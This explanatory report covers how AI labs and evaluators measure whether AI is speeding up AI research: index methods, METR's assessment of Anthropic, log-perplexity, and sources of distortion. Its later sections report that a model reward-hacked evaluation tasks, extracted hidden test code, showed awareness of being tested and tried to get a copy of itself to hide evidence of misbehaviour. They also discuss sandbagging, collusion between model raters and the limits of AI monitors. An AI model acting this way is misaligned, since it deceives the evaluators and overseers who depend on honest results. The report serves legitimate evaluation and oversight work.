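Laboratories can use estimates of uplift in researchers' work to predict how much faster their models should improve. They can also work backwards from the models' scores. If AI is speeding up a laboratory's research, new models should arrive sooner or improve by more each time, so scores should rise faster than before. This approach doesn't require guessing how well labour can replace compute, because the scores already reflect the laboratory's mix of the two. But a faster rise doesn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

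### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over several years. Models from 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026, and most tests from 2023 are now saturated. A capabilities index links old and new tests through the models that have taken both.

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. In the ECI, the pupils are models and the questions are whole benchmarks. The expected score is

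score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, as long as enough models overlap.

The table shows expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a = 0.1.

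| Model's ability (C) | Easy benchmark (D = 120) | Hard benchmark (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

Going from 73% to 74% on the hard benchmark takes only half a point of extra ability, while going from 98% to 99% on the easy one takes 7 points. A couple of lucky answers on the easy benchmark can therefore shift the ability estimate a lot, so the index score is very uncertain for a model that scores near 100% on most of the benchmarks.

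The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The margins of error can be wide even for well-known models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2 in December 2024, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from seven months earlier, scored 128.8, which is inside that interval.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks and unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that few scores link the internal benchmarks to the external ones, so AECI and public ECI scores are not directly comparable. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI because they don't have the internal results.

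### Fitting a line with a break

To get an acceleration factor from an index, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and picks a model at which the trend might have changed. She fits one straight line to the models up to that point and another to the models from that point on. The factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

Suppose a laboratory has trained seven models, one every four months.

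| Model | Month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 105 |
| C | 8 | 110 |
| D | 12 | 115 |
| E | 16 | 121 |
| F | 20 | 130 |
| G | 24 | 145 |

The scores clearly rise faster over time, but how much faster depends on the analysis. In the next table, the model at the break is included in both the line before it and the line after it.

| Analysis | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Acceleration factor |
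|---|---|---|---|
| Break at D | 15.0 | 29.7 | 2.0x |
| Break at E | 15.6 | 36.0 | 2.3x |
| Break at F | 17.4 | 45.0 | 2.6x |
| Break at D, without model G | 15.0 | 22.5 | 1.5x |

Leaving out one model lowers the factor from 2.0x to 1.5x, and moving the break by eight months raises it to 2.6x. An analyst who chooses the break after seeing the scores can easily choose one that exaggerates the change.

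Anthropic had this problem in April 2026, when it measured the effect of Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The higher figure depends almost entirely on one model that came out two months after Opus 4.6.

A stricter test is whether a curve that bends upwards predicts new scores better than a straight line. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to past data on four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

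The best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. At that time, AI wrote very little of the code at Anthropic. An index can therefore start growing almost twice as fast for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used the same approach in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. It examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

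METR had far more than benchmark scores. Its list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and which staff were responsible for which advances. METR also saw sample tasks from the internal benchmarks and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. The interviews covered many topics agreed in advance but left out the most sensitive ones. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of data and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

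METR reached its own conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic for help as well as access. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR's team often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring acceleration.

The main estimates were as follows.

| Comparison | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
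| The same comparison with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement for October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

The second and third rows come from Bot Mutiny's account of the report. The confidence interval in the first row covers random error within one method of analysis, but not the choice of method. That choice matters more at the low end, because a factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

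The 1.9x is a measurement, whereas the 2x is a judgement that also draws on interviews, surveys and internal data that Anthropic mostly redacted. The judgement applies only to "well-specified tasks", meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all the underlying figures come from Anthropic.

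The estimates rose through the autumn as newer models were added to the data. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express reports that METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

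Including unreleased models makes the estimate more current, but can distort it if the analyst dates them differently from the rest. Suppose that in the invented series, model F was released in month 20, and model G finished training in month 24 and will be released in month 26. Using release dates for both makes the gap six months instead of four. The slope from F to G then falls from 45 to 30 points a year, and the factor with the break at F falls from 2.6x to 1.7x.

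The 1.4x for all developers is harder to interpret. METR offers two explanations for why it is lower than the 1.9x for Anthropic's models alone. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case the baseline is too low and 1.9x is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The other developers' scores would then be a poor guide to real progress, and 1.9x might be closer to the truth. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without the internal scores.

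### Could something else explain the steeper line?

A single step up in model size can look like a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview may be an example, since it belonged to a new class of Claude models above Opus. Suppose a laboratory gains 5 points every four months throughout, except that one larger model brings an extra 10 points. The table shows the factor with the break at month 12.

| Models included | Scores from month 12 on | Acceleration factor |
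|---|---|---|
| Up to month 24 | 115, 120, 135, 140 | 1.8x |
| Up to month 32 | 115, 120, 135, 140, 145, 150 | 1.5x |

The laboratory's normal pace never changed, but in the first analysis it appears to have nearly doubled. The jump's effect on the estimate shrinks as more models come out.

This explanation was quite plausible in the spring, because Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview. It became less plausible in the autumn. A one-off jump should make the factor fall over time, but the factor rose from 1.7x to 1.9x when METR added the unreleased models. Those models could still belong to a second new tier, but METR's finding on training compute is evidence against that.

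Tuning to benchmarks could also raise the scores. If Anthropic trains its models on tasks that resemble its internal tests, they will improve faster on those tests than on other work. Most of the tasks in the AECI are easy to check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. METR lists the emphasis on easily checked tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. But it also notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world impact.

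The scale may be uneven. A factor of 2x is accurate only if ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom. Multiplying all the scores by the same number would not change the factor, but stretching one part of the scale would. Suppose that in the series of seven models, every three recorded points above 121 represent only two real ones. The true scores of F and G would then be 127 and 137 instead of 130 and 145, and the factor with the break at D would be 1.4x instead of 2.0x.

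This is a concern for the AECI because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, leaving few tests to calibrate the upper part of the scale. A similar problem came up with Mythos Preview. The writer Benjamin Todd reported that outsiders thought the model was on trend on the ECI, while the AECI appeared to show about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both claims used the same AECI scores from Anthropic. If so, the disagreement was about how to analyse or convert the scores, not what the model could do.

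### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR had the company's figures for each area of training.

An acceleration of 1.9x from the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year adds about 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. If AECI points are about the same size, training compute would have had to grow by an extra factor of more than eight every year to explain the acceleration, and METR would almost certainly have noticed that.

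With compute ruled out, the remaining explanation is better research, which could come from AI, people, or both. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The reasons it gives publicly are mostly indirect, such as the surveys and interviews in which staff described large gains from AI.

The 80% applies to October 2026, not to the whole year since the break. METR believes that other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This fits Anthropic's view, based on interviews with the people involved, that human researchers were behind the advances in Mythos Preview. The steeper line since October 2025 therefore averages over a period in which the main cause probably changed.

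If progress is 2x the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, not 2. Without AI, the laboratory would have reached 1.2x the earlier rate, so AI raised it from 1.2x to 2x. The table repeats this calculation for other values, assuming that AI contributed nothing in the baseline period.

| Acceleration factor | Effect of AI if its share is 80% | Effect of AI if its share is 50% |
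|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 3x | 2.1x | 1.5x |

AI's contribution could therefore be anything from almost nothing to a doubling of the pace of progress, even if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration. This range matters because Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the pace expected without AI, as well as with past progress.

Staff surveys provide a rough check. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift reported for Mythos Preview, or about 40x. That implies a weight of about 0.19 for labour in the formula from the previous section. With this weight, the 12x uplift in October's poll implies that progress is 1.6 times as fast, and with the weight of 0.3 that matches Cotra's guess, 2.1 times as fast. Both results are compatible with METR's estimates, but the poll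 was too informal to add much support to them.

Before looking at the internal data, METR's team thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a small speed-up, of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Most of the METR staff on the project eventually settled on about 2x, but some disagreement remained. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

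The team also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. This goes against the view that a shortage of experiments will soon cancel out the gains from AI. However, METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its current view.

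METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because further automation could speed up progress again if there is no bottleneck. Some of the growth rates it saw had also risen further in recent months. The estimate could instead be too high if METR gave too little weight to advances by people, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

### Log-perplexity as a second measure

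An index measures a model after all its training. Developers can also measure the base model that pretraining produces, by testing how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. Log-perplexity is the average error of these predictions. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity is 1.03.

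OpenAI published its own series on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The company tests its models on a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki suggests that the measure could be a basis for common limits on development. The table gives the main values. Perplexity, in the last column, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among.

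| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The scores have improved unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that they differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. They then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and another between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model.

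OpenAI's data also shows a steep acceleration in 2026, but the company explains it differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The two accounts can both be true, because they concern different companies and OpenAI's covers only pretraining, whereas the AECI reflects every stage of training. OpenAI also lists growth in compute as a cause, which METR ruled out as the explanation at Anthropic.

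Log-perplexity is hard to compare between models that use different tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens), even when the models read the same code.

| | Tokens | Average error per token | Total error | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 250 | 0.90 | 225 | 0.32 |
| Model Y | 200 | 1.05 | 210 | 0.30 |

Model Y predicts the text better than Model X but has a higher log-perplexity, because its tokens are longer and each one is harder to guess. Dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes makes the scores comparable, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested that laboratories may need to do this. Microsoft could already report a score comparable with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

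The tokeniser may matter within OpenAI's own series too. OpenAI adopted one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. If they don't, the later models probably look slightly worse relative to GPT-4 than they really are. The flat stretch would then understate progress, and the improvement in 2026 would look more sudden than it was. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but considers it possible because OpenAI had little held-out data.

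The choice of test data can also favour some models. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Agents now write much of the code at AI companies, and if a sample includes code written by agents, models trained on similar output may predict it especially well.

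Log-perplexity's largest omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities but does not lower its log-perplexity. Log-perplexity stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even though the best ECI scores began growing 90% faster during that period, mainly because of reasoning models.

A flat stretch also makes a poor baseline for an acceleration factor. If log-perplexity fell by 0.02 over three years and then by 0.08 in one year, dividing the slopes would give 12x. That figure would describe pretraining at one company after an unusually slow period and would greatly exaggerate the change in the pace of AI research.

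Even the size of an improvement is hard to judge, because some of the text is impossible to predict and nobody knows how much. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's sample removed almost half of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable score is 0.6, but only 29% if it is 0.4. As models approach the limit, each further improvement in score will look smaller on the chart, although OpenAI expects it to bring a larger gain in ability.

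## How models and developers can distort the results

A model can distort these measurements by scoring highly without doing the task, or by holding back and scoring badly. The company that made it can also distort them through its choice of tasks, models, dates and comparisons. These distortions can push a result up or down, often without any intention to mislead.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent asked to make a training script run faster might skip the training and hand in a model that someone else had already trained. A scorer that checks only the running time and the finished model would record a huge speed-up. If nobody notices, the result overstates the agent's ability. If evaluators notice and count the attempt as a failure, the result may understate it, because the agent might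 have been able to do the task honestly.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

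METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the same attempts can give such different answers. In 100 attempts at two-hour tasks, a model solves 80 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 10. In 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it solves 35 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 25. The last column gives the task length at which METR's curve crosses 50% if it passes through both success rates.

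| Treatment of cheating | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 80% | 35% | 8.4 hours |
| Discarded | 89% | 58% | 24 hours |
| Counts as success | 90% | 75% | 128 hours |

If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds well over 50% of the time at both lengths, and the curve falls to 50% only at 128 hours. That is eight times the length of the longest task, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

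Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done as well on those attempts as on the rest. Models may cheat more when they are stuck, in which case the remaining attempts are the easier ones and the measured horizon is too long. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. This helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

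All three calculations also depend on METR catching the cheating. In the invented example, if the evaluators missed one in five cases of cheating and recorded them as honest successes, the horizon under METR's usual rule would rise from 8.4 to about 11.5 hours.

METR considered none of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. A chart plotting Sol after Opus 4.6 would therefore show no growth in the time horizon over four and a half months. If cheating counted as success, the same chart would show the time horizon doubling about once a month.

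METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on scores supplied by Sol's developer.

METR believes that the prompts in the agent software and the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could get different time horizons for the same model just because one stated more clearly which shortcuts were forbidden.

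A model can also score well without cheating, even when its work isn't useful. METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of real software tasks from its trial with experienced developers. The agent's code often passed all automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review.

### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would do the most damage to tests that companies use to rule out an ability. In the earlier example, a company thought there was a 10% chance that its model could do an entry-level researcher's job. After the model failed the test, the company lowered its estimate to below 1%. If a model with the ability would hide it half the time, the same failure would lower the estimate only to about 7%.

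Test awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. It can distort results even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. A model might behave more carefully in a test than in real work, so evaluators would underestimate how often it misbehaves. It might also try harder to find out how the scoring works, which could raise its score.

METR saw substantial test awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with the report mainly because test awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible, partly because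 the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

There is much less evidence that models sandbag on research tasks. When METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning in 2025, it judged deliberate underperformance unlikely but found many cases of cheating. The models' known misbehaviour in these tests therefore mostly raises scores, although evaluators worry most about sandbagging, which would lower them.

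A lack of evidence of sandbagging is reassuring only if evaluators would notice it. METR took some comfort in the fact that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. OpenAI had caught it, told METR about internal incidents and avoided training the model on its written reasoning, because that training could have taught it to conceal its intentions. METR thought that a company able to detect these problems would probably detect worse ones.

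METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This is still only a fear, but the incidents OpenAI reported give it some basis. They included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators study a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. Testing the finished model can't settle whether it did, because a test doesn't show what happened during training.

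### What companies gain from high and low figures

A high figure suggests to investors that a company's models are valuable and that the company may pull ahead of its competitors. It may also attract researchers who want to work where progress is fastest. A low figure keeps the company below a capability threshold and draws less attention from regulators.

How strong these incentives are depends on what a developer must do when it crosses a threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company would have to halt development on reaching Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it has a strong reason to stay below that level. Anthropic's incentive has been weaker since February 2026, when it loosened its rules so that crossing its threshold no longer stops training or release in most circumstances.

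A company can also benefit from reporting a high figure and a low one at the same time, because investors are more likely to remember the high one and regulators the low one. Both figures can be true, since uplift and acceleration are different quantities. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift for its staff and an acceleration well below 2x.

Anthropic also has a reason to credit people rather than AI for its progress, because a doubling meets its threshold only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it. The researchers it interviewed about the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview may also have been inclined to credit themselves. However, METR had no such interest and took a similar view of the acceleration in late 2025.

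### Choices that change the result

A company has to make many choices when it measures acceleration, and most of them can push the result either way.

| Choice | Makes AI's effect look larger | Makes it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An unusually slow period | A period that was already fast |
| Weights in an index of automation | More weight on coding | More weight on planning and judgement |
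| Effort to get a model's best performance | More effort for new models than for old ones | A simple setup, or a version with restricted abilities |
| Models included | The strongest internal models | Released models only |
| Date of measurement | Just after a strong new model | Just before one |
| Training | Practice on tasks like the benchmark | No such practice |

A company that improves its testing each year without retesting its old models will overstate its progress. Suppose an old model scored 40 with a simple setup but would have scored 50 with today's software, and a new model scores 60 with that software. The recorded gain is 20 points, but only 10 come from the model. The acceleration factor will also be too high if the company's testing methods have improved faster recently than they did in the baseline period.

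Restrictions, by contrast, can make a model appear less capable, because a model that refuses a task fails it even if it could have done it. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one, presumably so that safeguards would not hide what the model could do. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model without restrictions, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

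METR's 1.9x for Anthropic is higher than the 1.7x in the company's Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included new, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, one finished training in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. Anthropic's August risk report covered models as of mid-July, so it could not have included the last two. A company that can choose its reporting date could time a report to come out just before a much stronger model, although there is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

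METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes another case, Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and a label on the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so the survey would have produced the same unanimous result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or zero.

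Five employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up only with these five, because their answers implied a higher risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Checking answers this way corrects answers that overstated the risk but not answers that understated it.

METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it read only summaries of the conversations. It criticised the survey's design without accusing the company of trying to get a low result. But the framing, answer options and follow-ups all made it easier to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

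The wording of a result can also mislead when the estimate is close to a threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out how uncertain the company was about whether the true factor was above or below 2.

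Anthropic is still suspected of tuning its models to benchmarks, though METR thought the company might do less of this than other developers. A company can also do it unintentionally, for example by training its models on thousands of automatically scored programming problems because customers want models that program better.

### Models as judges of their own work

Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's success rates both depend on ratings by the companies' own models. People could not read so many sessions, and a model can apply the same instructions to each one. However, a rater that shares the agent's blind spots will accept the agent's mistakes.

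Suppose agents succeed at 40% of their tasks, and a rater recognises 95% of the successes but also accepts 20% of the failures. The reported success rate will be 50% (38% + 12%). If the company switches to a rater that recognises the same share of successes but accepts 30% of the failures, the reported rate rises to 56%, although the agents haven't improved.

People can correct for this by checking a random sample of successes and failures to see how often the rater is wrong:

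true rate = (reported rate − share of failures accepted) / (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

Here, that gives (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 40%. The correction works only if the people can tell good work from bad, which is hardest in open-ended research. The company also has to repeat the check for each new rater and each new kind of task.

A rater can also be too strict, and one that rejects unusual but correct work would make the result too low. More seriously, a rater could deliberately protect another model. No evaluator has reported this in a measurement of research acceleration, but Sol has tried to involve another copy of itself in concealing evidence, which is a reason to use raters from more than one developer.

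### Remedies and their limits

Reading transcripts is the most direct way to catch cheating, especially when evaluators can see the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's full reasoning. But if an evaluator ran each of the 228 tasks in METR's suite six times and spent 20 minutes on each transcript, reading them all would take 456 hours. Evaluators can use AI monitors to pick out suspicious attempts, but then they need to know how much the monitors miss. METR has published MALT, a dataset of natural and deliberately prompted examples of reward hacking, sandbagging and similar behaviour. Evaluators could use it to test their monitors, though it can't show how well the monitors would catch a kind of cheating that nobody has seen before.

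Keeping tasks private prevents a model from learning the answers in training and makes it harder for a company to tune its models to the tasks. It doesn't stop an agent from finding hidden material inside the test environment, as Sol did. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a task is broken or its scorer is too lenient.

Publishing results under several scoring rules shows how much they depend on how cheating is scored. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers might have concluded that Sol was no better than Opus 4.6. But publishing several figures also lets readers choose the one they prefer. METR reduced this risk by saying that none of the three was a robust measurement. A company might not add that caveat if its numbers were more favourable.

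Fixing the method in advance limits a company's freedom to choose whatever gives the best result. Before it sees any scores, the company can write down the baseline, the models to include, the reporting date, how it will treat cheating and the wording of its surveys. METR advised Anthropic to word its survey questions neutrally and to add an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%, or to let people enter any percentage. But a fixed method can become outdated as tests saturate and models find new ways to cheat. The company then has to change it, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a change was necessary or was chosen to improve the results. Running the old and new methods side by side for a while would show how much of the difference in results comes from the change in method.

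Comparing independent measures is probably the best protection, because a distortion in one is less likely to affect them all. For instance, reward hacking can raise a benchmark score but has no direct effect on how much a company spends on research. METR recommended that Anthropic report this spending, along with changes in the efficiency of its algorithms.

However, measures can be less independent than they look. Employees who have seen their model's high scores may report larger gains in a survey, and a company that supplies all the data can make the same mistake in several places. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR avoided this problem by running its own tests and noting that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research since its release. Evidence from public use becomes available months after a company starts using a model internally, or never if the company doesn't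 release the model.

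## How the results enter decisions about release and internal use

Each company has to judge from these imperfect measurements whether it has crossed a threshold, and then decide what to do with its models. Its own staff run most of the tests, write the finding and approve it.

Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Version 3.0 moved much of the argument into risk reports, which cover several models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for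 August describes further changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports. For the section on misaligned models, it also includes a review by Claude, a model of the kind being assessed.

After the finding, the company may release the model as usual, add safeguards, limit access to selected customers, keep the model for internal use, or stop training. The decision depends on both the threshold finding and how likely the company thinks the model is to cause a catastrophe. Two companies that have both doubled their pace with AI could face different risks if only one monitored its agents closely. A reviewer can therefore agree with a company about the risk but disagree about the threshold, as METR did with Anthropic in November 2026.

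### The February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR noted that Anthropic's main evidence was the survey of 16 employees.

In its May review, METR found this evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only what Anthropic presented in the report. Other evidence persuaded it, such as early results from a test called MirrorCode and the model's record in public use.

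The public had been using the model for about three months by then, so the review came too late to delay the release.

METR could still influence the document. It reviewed the report as it first received it, then wrote a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both and recommended that readers use the first review. This let readers see how the argument looked before outside criticism, which a corrected report alone would not have shown.

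### How the argument changed

As its tests saturated, Anthropic replaced scores below a fixed line with other kinds of evidence.

| Document, 2026 | Subject | Main evidence | Finding on the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| February risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey of 16 employees | Not crossed |
| April system card | Claude Mythos Preview | Trend in scores, interviews about its causes, judgement of the model's abilities | Not crossed, with less confidence than before |
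| August risk report | Models up to 15 July | Indicators of the pace of research | Not crossed, with a speed-up below 2x |
| September system card | Claude Opus 5.5 | Judgement of the model's abilities, internal measures of pace | Not crossed, with no sustained doubling due to AI |
| System card of 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Assessment of that model | Not crossed, but uncertain |
| Share prospectus of 10 November | Future models and the company as a whole | Forecasts and the overall rate of progress | Crossed |

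The burden of proof changed as well. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold before deploying it without the required safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic compared its best estimate with 2x. The two approaches give very different results when the estimate is uncertain.

Suppose a laboratory's estimates have the same relative margin of error as METR's estimate of 1.9x, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The next table shows how high the estimate would have to be before the laboratory acted, assuming errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

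| Rule | Estimate at which the laboratory acts |
|---|---|
| Act unless 95% sure that the true factor is below 2 | 1.5x |
| Act when the best estimate reaches 2 | 2.0x |
| Act only when 95% sure that the true factor is above 2 | 2.6x |

A laboratory using the strictest rule would act at about the level Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 in September, while one using the most lenient rule would still not have acted after METR's November assessment. Anthropic's policy sets no required level of confidence, so whoever writes the finding has to choose one.

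### Just below two

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says the August risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic put the speed-up just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. If that indicator had the margin of error assumed above, there would have been about a 46% chance that the true speed-up was over 2.

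Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is, the rating was unchanged, but Anthropic held it with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. But METR's May review gives the February conclusion as "very low", so the rating may have risen.

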